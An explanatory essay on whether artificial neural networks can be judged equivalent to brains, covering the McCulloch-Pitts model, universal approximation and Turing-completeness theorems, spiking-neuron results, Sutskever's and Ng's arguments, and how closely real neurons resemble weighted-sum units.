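# Whether Artificial Neural Networks Can Be Judged Equivalent to Brains Without Knowing How Brains Compute

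## The two kinds of network and the argument about them

Artificial neural networks are computing systems made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are one example. The units derive from a mathematical model of the nerve cell published in 1943, and the brain is also a network of cells that pass signals to one another. Some people infer from this similarity, and from theorems about what artificial networks can compute, that machines are close to doing what brains do. Critics answer that the theorems don't cover how large the network must be, how much data it needs or how it learns, and that nobody can judge how far machines still have to go without knowing what brains compute. The dispute bears on forecasts of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, because some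 forecasters use the brain as their benchmark.

### The artificial unit

An artificial unit takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes this weighted sum through a fixed function. Take a unit with three inputs, weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, and a constant of −0.6. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the weighted sum is

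(0.5 × 1) + (−0.3 × 0) + (0.4 × 1) − 0.6 = 0.3

A common fixed function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output here is 0.3. If each input is either 0 or 1, there are eight possible patterns, and only 1, 0, 1 gives this unit an output above zero. In effect, the unit detects the condition "first and third, but not second".

Engineers arrange such units in layers. Each unit in the first layer forms its own weighted sum of the raw inputs, such as the brightness of pixels in a picture. That layer's outputs are the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the answer. The layers need the fixed function, which is non-linear, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Without it, a hundred layers could do no more than one.

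Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. It compares the network's output on an example with the desired output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the unit above should have output 1, so that it fell short by 0.7. A standard rule changes each weight by the shortfall, times that weight's input, times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the outer two weights and the constant each rise by 0.07, and the middle weight stays the same because its input was 0. The same inputs now give 0.57 + 0.47 − 0.53 = 0.51, which is closer to 1. In a network of many layers, the hard part is working out how much a weight in an earlier layer contributed to an error in the final output. Backpropagation is the standard method.

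Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also multiply activations (the outputs of units) by one another, an operation this picture lacks. For each word in a text, a transformer computes several lists of numbers. It multiplies one word's list, entry by entry, by another word's list, and the sum of the products helps determine how much information passes between the two words. The strength of the link between them therefore changes from sentence to sentence, although the weights stay fixed after training. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers bear "very little resemblance" to anything he expects to find in the brain.

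### The neuron

A neuron is a cell that maintains a voltage across its membrane. At rest, the inside is roughly 70 thousandths of a volt below the outside. Signals from other neurons arrive mostly on the cell's branches, called dendrites, and raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the neuron produces a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike runs along a fibre called the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses it triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and changes the voltage of the receiving cell, exciting or inhibiting it depending on the synapse.

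The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* puts the number of connections between them at 100 trillion, while Plus' *Maths in a minute* (2021) gives a range of 100 to 300 trillion. That is an average of roughly 1,200 to 3,500 connections per neuron.

In the artificial unit, weights stand for the strengths of synapses, the weighted sum for the membrane voltage, and the fixed function for the threshold. Because a unit's output can take intermediate values and a spike can't, people usually read the output as a firing rate, the number of spikes per second. Some neurons do seem to signal by firing rate. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires more the further the animal's body stretches.

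Other features of nervous systems have no obvious counterpart in the unit. Some neurons pass electrical current directly to each other. Chemicals called neuromodulators spread over wide regions and alter how whole circuits behave for seconds or minutes. "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network," the neurobiologist Mac Shine told the magazine. Such features may not add anything to what the brain computes, since a living cell also has to feed and repair itself. But the parallel between neurons and units doesn't by itself show which details a builder can safely leave out.

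### From the 1943 model to adjustable weights

The common ancestor of these networks is a paper by a neurophysiologist and a young logician. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, set out to describe nervous activity in the language of formal logic. They made five assumptions:

- A neuron either fires or does not.
- It fires when a certain fixed number of its synapses are excited within a brief period, whatever their position on the cell and whatever happened before.
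- The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
- Activity at any inhibitory synapse prevents firing altogether.
- The structure of the net never changes.

On these assumptions, a neuron's firing amounts to a statement that is true or false. A neuron that needs two excited synapses to fire, and that receives excitatory inputs from the first and third sources and an inhibitory input from the second, fires on the pattern 1, 0, 1 and no other, as the weighted unit above does. McCulloch and Pitts proved that logical expressions of a certain type can describe every net without loops, and that for every such expression there is a net that realises it.

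As an example, McCulloch and Pitts modelled an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if the contact lasts longer. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one time step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and then fell silent. The "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps. A handful of model neurons reproduces the illusion, but McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that nets built on other assumptions about the receptors would also have reproduced it.

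They also compared their nets with the Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. They stated that a net can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can if it has such a tape, and only some of them if it does not.

In the paper, McCulloch and Pitts already warned against reading too much into results of this kind. Real nervous systems learn, which violates the assumption of an unchanging net, so they showed that a larger, unchanging net with loops could stand in for one whose synapses alter. They called the substitutes "fictitious" and wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They regarded learning in a real brain as some lasting physical change that their calculus did not describe. They also noted that indefinitely many different nets realise any given expression,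 so observing behaviour can never single out the net behind it. Both camps in the present dispute can use this point, since it implies that a machine may match a brain's behaviour without sharing its wiring, and that such a match would reveal little about how the brain produces that behaviour.

Adjustable weights came later. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that use strengthens the pathways between neurons. Frank Rosenblatt then built learning into the perceptron, a network that adjusts the weights on its connections depending on whether its predictions are right. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) presented it as a theory of a "hypothetical nervous system". Rosenblatt (1962) still insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", while acknowledging its simplifications. The modern artificial unit replaced the abrupt threshold with a graded function. Backpropagation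 needs a graded function because it relies on small changes in a weight causing small changes in the output.

The two fields have since moved apart, as David Sussillo recounts in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the 1943 framework is "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. He objects to its assumptions about biology. Its theorems remain true of nets that satisfy those assumptions, so an argument from equivalence can still be made even if the biology that inspired it is rejected.

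### The disputed inference

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Brains are networks of neurons, and their abilities come from what those networks compute.
2. Artificial networks can represent whatever such networks compute.
3. So artificial systems are near brain-like capability.

Few people working on AI would dispute the first premise. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton say the field was originally motivated by a version of it, which is that human intelligence emerges from highly parallel networks of fairly simple neurons that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Premise 2 relies on universality, the proven ability of certain classes of network to represent every function of a given kind if the network can be as large as needed. Applying this to the brain also requires assuming that neurons compute functions of that kind.

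Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has defended the inference in both a loose and a careful form. The loose form comes from a speech at the University of Toronto, which awarded Sutskever an honorary degree on 6 June 2025 (Kalvapalle, 2025). "The brain is a biological computer," Sutskever said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, and asked why a digital computer could not do the same things. This is an argument that brain-like machines are possible, and it has no bearing on how soon they might be built.

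Sutskever made the careful version of the argument ten years earlier, in the January 2015 essay *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, and tried to close that gap with a calculation. He started from the claim that a human neuron fires at most about 100 times per second, or about ten times in a tenth of a second. People recognise faces and objects in that time, so the brain must do it in about ten successive steps. If one layer of artificial units can do the work of one step, a large ten-layer network with the right weights can do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. The network would not need to be impossibly large, because the brain itself is not.

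The argument depends on how many artificial units it takes to match one neuron. The essay concedes that real neurons might turn out to be much more powerful than artificial ones, or much less, and that its conclusion is a "plausible hypothesis" rather than a scientific fact. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), called a later statement of the same argument "extraordinarily dubious" because it assumes that the two kinds of neuron are computationally equivalent. The objection is fair, but "extraordinarily" overstates it. If copying one neuron took a small network several layers deep, ten layers would become several tens, and the number of units would grow by some factor. The argument would still work, but with a more expensive network, and whether anyone could afford it would depend on that factor. Sutskever has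 moved some way towards the critics, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that human neurons may "do more compute than we think", in which case "things might be more difficult".

### Four claims that the inference runs together

Between premise 2 and the conclusion lie several separate claims, each of which can hold while the next one down the list fails:

- **Represented:** some setting of the weights makes some network compute the function.
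- **Affordable:** a network of a size that people can build and run is enough.
- **Learned:** training on the data that exists will find suitable weights.
- **Performed:** an actual system does the task, as well as a brain does it.

A network's ability to represent a function is of little practical use if it needs too many units. A network can work as a lookup table, giving the right answer to every possible input, if it has one unit for each input pattern. With 30 inputs of 0 or 1, that takes about a billion units. With 300, it takes about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Sutskever made the same point about networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output), remarking that everything is possible with exponential resources and that this will never matter in a finite universe.

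The size a network needs also depends on what each element can do. In the essay, Sutskever pointed out in favour of artificial networks that one with two hidden layers can sort a list of numbers using a modest number of units, whereas a circuit of simple logic gates with two hidden layers would have to be gigantic. The same comparison shows why the critics worry about neurons. If a neuron is to an artificial unit as the unit is to a logic gate, the number of units needed to copy a network of neurons could rise just as steeply.

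Training may fail to find a network even when one of practical size exists. The parity problem, for example, asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For 31 digits, one hidden layer of 31 threshold units is enough, and a programmer can write down the weights by hand. Yet when Sutskever tried to train networks on parity, they learned it for 25 digits and for 29 but never for 31. According to the essay, the likely reason is that training begins by picking up simple correlations between input and output, and parity has none. This was one researcher's informal trial, and the essay does not claim that longer strings are unlearnable. Guerzhoy's lecture slides *Overview* (2016), which draw on Sutskever's material, contrast networks with programming languages. Python can express any computation, but at that time no learning algorithm could take a large set of inputs and outputs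 and produce a Python program that maps one to the other.

The amount of training data is a further constraint. Sutskever's essay gives a rough guarantee: a network whose weights each take 32 bits of storage will do about as well on new cases as on old ones once it has more than 32 training examples per weight. A network with one weight per synapse, using the low estimate of 100 trillion synapses, would need 3,200 trillion examples to meet that condition, or over a million for each of the roughly 2.5 billion seconds in an 80-year life. That many would be enough, but real networks often manage with far fewer, so the figure is not an estimate of what a brain-sized network needs. Even a proof that a network of limited size can represent a function does not establish how much data the network would need to learn it.

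The implications hold in the other direction. If a system performs a task, then a network of feasible size has represented the function, and training has found the weights from available data. Evidence of performance therefore establishes the other three claims for that task, without any premise about brains.

### Two conclusions about the remaining distance

The critics conclude that no one can measure the gap between representation and performance without knowing what brains compute. A questioner in the online thread *how do short-timeliners reason about the differences between brain and AI?* put the burden of proof on those who expect human-level AI soon. If AI can reach that level without the brain's apparent complexity, the questioner wrote, "I wonder why those structures are not needed."

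A much larger audience met a version of this view in the Machine Learning Specialization, a beginners' course from DeepLearning.AI and Stanford taught by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. TechRepublic's *Coursera releases updated Machine Learning Specialization course* (2022) reported its launch that July. One lecture discusses possible paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what this text calls human-level AI. Ng argues that simulating the brain would be an extremely difficult route, because artificial units are far simpler than any biological neuron and science has almost no idea how the brain works. Ng also doubts that the rapid progress of narrow systems, which do one task each, counts as progress towards AGI, and says that reaching it might take decades or even centuries. But Ng finds hope in experiments in which brain tissue rewired to a new sense learned to process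 it, since they suggest that a small number of learning algorithms might account for much of intelligence.

ChatGPT appeared a few months after the course. In April 2025, Quanta Magazine wrote that artificial networks were solving scientific problems that had stumped people for decades. In the November 2025 interview, Patel treated it as obvious that models were better than the average human at language, mathematics and coding. These are single systems that work across many fields, which is hard to reconcile with progress only in narrow tools. The doubt about general progress has therefore held up much less well than Ng's warning about simulating a brain. That warning still stands, because none of these systems is a brain simulation.

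Those on the other side conclude that the brain can be left out of the measurement. One reply in the forum thread compared people and machines directly, saying that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, knew far more facts than any individual while having, by the writer's guess, a hundredth as many parameters. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), a letter that never mentions neurons, also proposes a direct comparison. Its "Turing-AGI Test" gives a computer or a skilled professional several days of work through an ordinary internet-connected machine. A judge designs the tasks and keeps them secret beforehand, since developers end up tuning their systems to any published test. The job might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with live calls and feedback. The machine passes if it can "carry out the work task as well as a skilled human".

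Ng has changed his view of what would count as evidence of AGI, but this does not mean he thinks AGI is imminent. In the same letter, he accuses companies of lowering the bar so that they can claim to have reached it. A test of this sort can show whether a system has reached AGI, and repeated tests can show how fast systems improve. A failure is harder to interpret, because the score gives little indication of whether the missing ability needs more computing power or a new idea. Learning may be one such missing ability. When Patel asked whether people are still better learners than models, Sutskever answered "absolutely", and he took the human example as proof that better machine learning is possible.

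## What the universality theorems prove

The claim that artificial networks can represent whatever a network of neurons computes rests on several theorems, most of them from 1989 to 1997. The theorems concern different kinds of network, and each holds only under certain conditions.

### One hidden layer

The best known is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with a single hidden layer, whose output is

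G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N)

Here x is the list of inputs, and the expression in each bracket is one hidden unit's weighted sum, with weights y and constant θ. Each α is the weight from a hidden unit to the output. The fixed function σ is continuous and sigmoidal, so it approaches 0 for very negative sums and 1 for very positive ones. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f of inputs between 0 and 1 and every tolerance ε above zero, some network of this form stays within ε of f at every point. The theorem sets no limit on N, the number of hidden units, or on the size of the weights.

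With one input, it is easy to see why this works. A large weight makes σ so steep that the unit acts as a step, with output 0 below some value of the input and 1 above it. Steps of the right heights add up to a staircase, which can follow any continuous curve. For example, a network can follow x² between 0 and 1 with an error of about 0.01 by starting from a constant of 0.01 and adding a step of height 0.02 wherever x² reaches 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98. This takes 49 hidden units, and halving the error roughly doubles the number.

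With several inputs, each unit's step runs along a flat boundary that divides the input space in two. A second hidden layer could combine these divisions into small boxes and give each box its own height. Cybenko proved the result for a single hidden layer by contradiction. If such networks could not approximate some continuous function to any desired accuracy, there would be a way to distribute positive and negative mass over the input space, not zero everywhere, so that every possible unit's output, weighted by that mass, averaged to zero. Because steep units are nearly steps, the mass on each side of every flat boundary would have to total zero, which is possible only if the mass is zero everywhere. The proof shows that suitable network weights exist but doesn't provide a way to find them.

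The choice of σ matters little. In *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, Hornik (1991) proved the same result for any function that is continuous, bounded and not constant. The result extends to the function described earlier, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. That function is unbounded, but subtracting a shifted copy of it gives a bounded ramp, which meets Hornik's conditions. Polynomials are an exception. If σ is a polynomial of degree 3, a network with one hidden layer can compute only polynomials of degree 3 or less, however many units it has.

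### How many units

Cybenko's theorem doesn't give the number of terms needed, but he suspected that "the overwhelming majority of approximation problems will require astronomical numbers of terms", because the difficulty of approximation grows so quickly with the number of inputs. If each of ten inputs needs 50 intervals, as in the staircase, the approximation has to cover 50^10 boxes, or about 10^17.

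Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that a network with one hidden layer of N units can exactly reproduce any assignment of outputs to N distinct inputs. This is the lookup table described earlier. A hundred yes-or-no inputs have 2^100 possible combinations, so this lookup table takes 2^100 hidden units, or about 10^30.

A cleverer construction can't do much better for most functions. Each setting of a network's weights gives only one function. There are 2^(2^100) yes-or-no functions of 100 inputs, so singling one out takes 2^100 bits. If each weight has 32 bits, the weights of a hidden unit with 100 inputs take up 3,264 bits, including its constant and output weight. Most functions therefore need at least about 4 × 10^26 hidden units.

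Useful functions are not typical, however. Parity, for example, needs only one hidden threshold unit per digit, because it has a structure that a network can use. The functions that brains compute must also have a lot of structure, or 86 billion neurons couldn't compute them. But estimating how many artificial units those functions need requires knowing how many units match one neuron, and the approximation theorem doesn't provide that number.

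### Networks as computers

A network without loops produces its answer in a fixed number of steps, while a network with loops can carry information forward in time and run for as long as a task requires. McCulloch and Pitts's nets needed an external tape to match the power of a Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, removed the need for the tape by storing its contents in the activations. They proved that networks with loops can simulate every Turing machine, taking about four steps for each step of the machine. A single network of 1,058 units can run any program if its input includes a description of the program.

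The network stores a string of 0s and 1s as a single fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The string 1, 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To put a 0 in front, the network divides by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 0.453125. To read the first symbol, it computes 4 × 0.453125 − 2 = −0.1875 and replaces the negative result with 0, which is the symbol. To remove that symbol, it computes 4 × 0.453125 − 1, which restores 0.8125. Each operation is a weighted sum followed by a fixed function that replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The network's memory consists of two such fractions, one for the tape on each side of the machine's current position.

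This memory is unlimited only because the activations have unlimited precision. Each stored symbol takes two binary digits, so a 64-bit number can hold at most 32 symbols. If noise disturbs an activation by one part in a thousand, only about the first four symbols remain readable. Siegelmann and Sontag note that a network of fixed size with hard thresholds, whose outputs are always 0 or 1, is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. This limitation is less severe than it sounds, because a laptop without external storage also has a fixed number of states. A realistic network can gain memory by adding units, as a computer does by adding chips, but then its size grows with the task.

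### Spikes and their timing

Neurons send spikes, but none of these networks do. In *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, Maass (1997) compared the two kinds of network using a simplified spiking neuron. Each incoming spike briefly raises or lowers the neuron's potential by an amount scaled by a weight. The timing of a single spike encodes a number, with earlier spikes for larger numbers. Maass chose this code because monkeys' visual areas can finish a computation in 20 to 30 milliseconds, which is barely long enough to measure a firing rate when neurons fire fewer than 100 spikes per second.

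If the potential rises and falls along slopes, an earlier or stronger input makes the neuron reach its threshold sooner, so its firing time can represent a weighted sum. Maass used this to show that a network of spiking neurons can simulate any network of threshold units using a proportional number of neurons. Spiking networks with one hidden layer can also approximate every continuous function. The slopes are essential because, if each spike instead adds a rectangular pulse, no spiking network of any size can test whether one number is exactly the sum of two others.

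For the reverse direction, Maass cites his own proof that networks with sloped responses have the same power as a restricted random access machine, a standard model of a computer whose memory cells can be read in any order. When all the quantities are fractions, a Turing machine can simulate this computer exactly, and so can a looped artificial network of the kind Siegelmann and Sontag built. Each kind of network can therefore simulate the other, but not necessarily at the same size.

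Maass demonstrated the difference with the task of deciding whether any two of n numbers are equal. A single spiking neuron can do this by firing only when two spikes arrive together, whereas a sigmoidal network needs a number of hidden units that grows in proportion to n. Because two spikes are rarely enough to fire a real neuron, he also analysed a version in which six must coincide. In that version, a sigmoidal network needs at least 1,663 hidden units to match a neuron with 10,000 synapses. The gap is proven, but only for a function chosen to suit spiking neurons. Experiments that fit artificial networks to real neurons are a better guide to how many artificial units it usually takes to match one neuron.

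Even very noisy spiking neurons can carry out any digital computation as reliably as desired, according to Maass, but noise limits what they can do with continuous quantities.

### A single unit that reads its own output

In October 2026, a theorem reduced the number of units to one. In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) studied an artificial unit that works as language models do when they write. It computes one output from a list of numbers, appends it to the list and repeats the process on the longer list. They proved that such a unit can simulate any loop-free circuit of s units on n inputs, using on the order of ns + s² weights and s² steps. The simulation is exact for common fixed functions such as the threshold, and accurate to within any chosen error for others such as the sigmoid.

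The single unit computes the output of each circuit unit in turn. Its weights attach to positions counted back from the end of the list, so a value computed three steps ago is always multiplied by the third weight. Suppose four circuit units have their turns at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. The links from the first to the second and from the second to the third both span one step, so they would have to share a weight. If the turns come at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 instead, the six possible links span 1, 4, 6, 3, 5 and 2 steps, so each has its own weight. A set of numbers whose differences are all distinct is called a Sidon set. The largest member of such a set grows roughly as the square of the set's size, which is why the construction needs s² steps. Between turns, the unit outputs zero. The input must first be rewritten as a longer list, in a way that depends only on n and s.

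A circuit of a million units needs on the order of 10^12 steps. Leaving constant factors aside, the unit also has about 10^12 weights, so applying all of them at every step would take 10^24 multiplications. A computer that does 10^15 multiplications per second would take about 30 years. It could run the original circuit directly in less than a thousandth of a second, since even a fully connected circuit of that size has only about 5 × 10^11 links.

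A program can avoid most of this computation by skipping the steps that output zero, as Magen and colleagues did. They trained a conventional network to sort small photographs into ten categories, recorded the activations of its units on 4,000 pictures and trained a single repeated unit on the recordings. The unit agreed with the original network on 99.5 per cent of new pictures, and both were right about 72 per cent of the time. But without the idle steps, the program is just doing the original network's arithmetic one unit at a time. Magen and colleagues point out that they have not shown that this reduces the number of weights. The single unit has a simple form, but its list of weights still has to contain the whole circuit.

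The result makes it hard to infer from universality that a system is close to a brain. If the ability to represent whatever brains compute put a system close to brain-like capability, a single unit with a long enough list of weights would be close too, as would Siegelmann and Sontag's 1,058 units, and nobody believes that of either. Whatever separates a modern language model from these constructions must lie in its size, its speed and the weights it learned in training. This objection doesn't apply to Sutskever's careful argument, which never relied on universality alone.

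### Whether brains meet the conditions

Applying these theorems to brains requires further assumptions. The approximation theorem covers a fixed function from inputs to outputs, but a person's response to a question depends on memory and changes with learning. One remedy is to treat the brain's current state as an additional input and its next state as an additional output. A network can then approximate one step of brain activity, and its output state can be fed back in as input for the next step. However, small errors may build up over many steps, and the theorem does not rule this out.

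The assumption of continuity is also doubtful, because a tiny change in voltage can decide whether a neuron fires. For functions with abrupt boundaries, Cybenko proved that a network can get the answer right everywhere except in a region as small as one likes. Randomness is a more serious departure from the theorems' assumptions, and Hornik and colleagues list the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target among the reasons a network may fail. But the probability of each response is a function of the inputs, so a network can approximate those probabilities and a random number generator can then pick the response.

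A simpler argument avoids most of these details. Suppose that a brain can distinguish only finitely many inputs during a finite life, and that a copy needs to match its responses, or their probabilities, only to a certain number of digits. The brain's behaviour then amounts to a finite table, and for any finite table there is an artificial network that reproduces it. The premise is therefore very likely true, but it is nearly uninformative about brains, because the same reasoning applies to other physical systems, such as thunderstorms.

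### The claim that brains exceed computation

Kirkpatrick (2025), however, argues in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* that mathematicians deliberately made the theory of computation narrower than cognition, and that devices able to replicate people would need a new kind of computing. As examples, Kirkpatrick cites proofs of theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers, and neurons whose functions are more complex than those of transistors.

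Neither example establishes the conclusion. A theorem that can't be proved from one set of axioms may follow from a stronger set, and a computer can work with the stronger set just as people do. Evidence that neurons are complicated suggests that copying them would take many units, but they could still be computable.

The dissenters can draw a more precise argument from the theory of artificial networks. *Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) proves that networks with loops can compute things no Turing machine can if their weights may be any real numbers. The infinitely many digits of one weight could record whether each possible program eventually stops, a list that Turing proved no program can produce. A network with that weight could read off the answers. If synaptic strengths are truly continuous, brains might have similar powers. *The Super-Turing Computational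 Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Siegelmann, 2014) extends the claim to a biologically inspired model whose weights and connections change over time.

The stored digits must stay accurate for this to work, but reading a digit in base 4 means multiplying the stored number by 4, which also multiplies any error in it by 4. After ten digits, an error of one part in a million has grown to about the size of the signal. Real neurons are much noisier than that would allow. Maass cites experiments in which neurons in a dish, given the same current repeatedly, fired after slightly different delays. Once noise has made all but the first few digits irrelevant, a fraction with a few digits can replace the full number, and networks whose weights are fractions can't compute anything a Turing machine can't. This remains true when the connections change, provided the weights are fractions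 and a computable rule governs the changes, because a Turing machine can simulate those changes too.

This reply does not prove that brains are computable, since physics might contain an uncomputable process that noise doesn't spoil. But no finite set of observations could reveal such a process, because for any finite record there is a program that reproduces it. The possibility makes no practical difference to anyone who wants a machine that performs as well as a person, to within the variation that people already show.

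### What the theorems rule out

These theorems addressed a serious doubt about what neural networks could compute. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that the simple perceptron can represent only a narrow class of functions. For example, a single threshold unit can't compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. Minsky and Papert left open whether networks with more layers would do better. When such networks began to succeed in the 1980s, nobody knew whether this reflected a general ability or a lucky choice of problems. Hornik and colleagues posed that question in their introduction and concluded that the successes were "not just flukes".

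The theorems also rebut the objection that a network can never do some task because it only adds up weighted inputs, as long as the task amounts to a function of the kinds they cover. Critics who doubt that the network would be practical to build and run, that training could produce it, or that the task is such a function at all need evidence about the particular task.

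## Whether a neuron's signals amount to a weighted sum

The number of artificial units needed to match one neuron depends partly on how closely a neuron already works like a unit. A simple and widely used model of the neuron behaves almost exactly like an artificial unit when its inputs are steady. The resemblance weakens when the timing of individual spikes matters or when inputs affect one another on the dendrites.

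### Steady inputs

In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, incoming current raises the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting level. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, the voltage returns to rest, and the neuron pauses briefly before it can respond again. Between spikes, the voltage V, measured from rest, follows the equation

τ × dV/dt = D − V

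Here D is the drive, the level at which the voltage would settle if there were no threshold, and the time constant τ sets how quickly it gets there. Starting from rest, the voltage after time t is D × (1 − e^(−t/τ)). Solving for the moment when it reaches the threshold θ, and adding the pause p, gives the time between spikes:

T = p + τ × ln(D / (D − θ))

The firing rate is 1/T. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a drive of 30 millivolts, a threshold of 15 millivolts and a pause of 2 milliseconds, the logarithm is ln 2, or 0.693. T is then 2 + 13.9 = 15.9 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 63 times per second. A drive of 20 millivolts gives about 34 spikes per second, and a drive of 60 millivolts gives about 129. With a drive of 15 millivolts or less, the neuron never fires.

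Students plot this curve in Neuronal Dynamics' *Leaky-integrate-and-fire model*, an exercise that accompanies a textbook by Wulfram Gerstner and colleagues. In a similar exercise from Electronic Visions, students compare the curve with a fixed function commonly used in artificial units, which turns negative sums into zero. Both are flat up to a point and then rise. But the neuron's curve bends as it rises, and with a pause of 2 milliseconds after each spike, it cannot exceed 500 spikes per second.

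The drive is a weighted sum. Neuronal Dynamics' *Introduction* explains that the voltage response to a short pulse of current depends only on the total charge delivered, so a single number can describe the effect of a spike at a given synapse. If each spike from input j raises the voltage by w_j, and the input fires r_j times per second, its average contribution to the drive is τ × w_j × r_j. For example, an input that fires ten times per second and adds half a millivolt each time contributes 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 millivolts. Three hundred such inputs supply the 30 millivolts in the earlier example. The neuron's firing rate is then a fixed function of a weighted sum of its inputs' firing rates, which is the formula for an artificial unit.

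The derivation assumes that the inputs are small, numerous and steady for much longer than 20 milliseconds, and that their effects simply add. This approximation may be enough for many purposes. Naud and Gerstner write in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models* that researchers who study computation and coding don't need to model every detail of ion flow and protein interactions.

### Inputs at different times

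Suppose the same neuron has only two inputs, and each spike raises the voltage by 10 millivolts. If both spikes arrive together, the voltage jumps to 20 millivolts and the neuron fires. If they arrive 50 milliseconds apart, the first spike's effect has decayed to 10 × e^(−50/20) = 0.8 millivolts when the second arrives, so the voltage peaks at 10.8 millivolts and the neuron does not fire.

If each pattern repeats five times per second, both inputs fire at that rate in either pattern. But the neuron fires five times per second in one pattern and never in the other, so no function of the two input rates can give both outputs. With these numbers, the neuron fires only if the spikes arrive within about 14 milliseconds of each other.

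Neuroscientists distinguish a rate code, in which the number of spikes over some period carries the information, from a timing code, in which the moment of each spike matters. A timing code could carry much more information. A neuron that fires at most 100 times per second can send between 0 and 10 spikes in a tenth of a second, so a rate code allows 11 possible messages. If the receiving cell could tell apart spike times one millisecond apart, ten spikes could form about 1.7 × 10^13 patterns, ignoring the pause after each spike. Noise makes most of that capacity unusable, and the calculation does not show how much of it brains use. The speed of the monkey visual system, which led Maass to study timing codes, suggests that at least some tasks leave too little time for counting spikes.

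Because timing matters, the inputs can't be firing rates, but a weighted sum is still possible. A unit can have one input for each synapse in each millisecond of the recent past. If the weights shrink by about 5 per cent for each millisecond further back, the sum reproduces the leaking voltage, and the unit can tell the two patterns apart. This takes a million inputs for a neuron with 10,000 synapses and a memory of 100 milliseconds. With a loop, the unit receives its own previous voltage, multiplied by 0.95, and needs to store only one number.

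### Inputs that affect one another

The integrate-and-fire model is a point neuron, meaning it treats all inputs as arriving at one place. In a real neuron, they arrive on branching dendrites. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) explains that signals from distant synapses reach the cell body weaker and later than signals from near ones. If the branches were passive cables, this would make little difference to the formula, because distance would only change the weights and add delays.

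Synapses open channels, and the current through a channel depends on the voltage already present on that stretch of dendrite. At a typical excitatory synapse, the current is proportional to the gap between the local voltage and a level near zero. At a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, the gap is about 70 millivolts. If neighbouring inputs have already raised the branch to −35 millivolts, the same synapse passes about half as much current. Its weight therefore depends on what other inputs are doing, which the formula for a unit doesn't allow. The physicist Nima Dehghani concludes in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) that the point neuron is the weak-input limit of the membrane equation, a good approximation only while inputs barely disturb the local voltage.

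Channels called NMDA receptors have the opposite effect. They pass substantial current only if the chemical transmitter arrives while the branch is already excited, so inputs that arrive together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Patel and colleagues compare them to AND gates, which respond only when all their inputs are on. Dendrites also contain sodium and calcium channels that open above a local threshold and produce a dendritic spike, which travels towards the cell body. A neuron with such branches applies a threshold on each branch and then another at the cell body, so it resembles a two-layer network more than a single unit.

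In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues described spikes in human dendrites that a single input can trigger but that several simultaneous inputs can block, because too much excitation inactivates the dendrite's ion channels. Patel and colleagues note that this gives the branch a response like XOR, the logical operation whose output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on.

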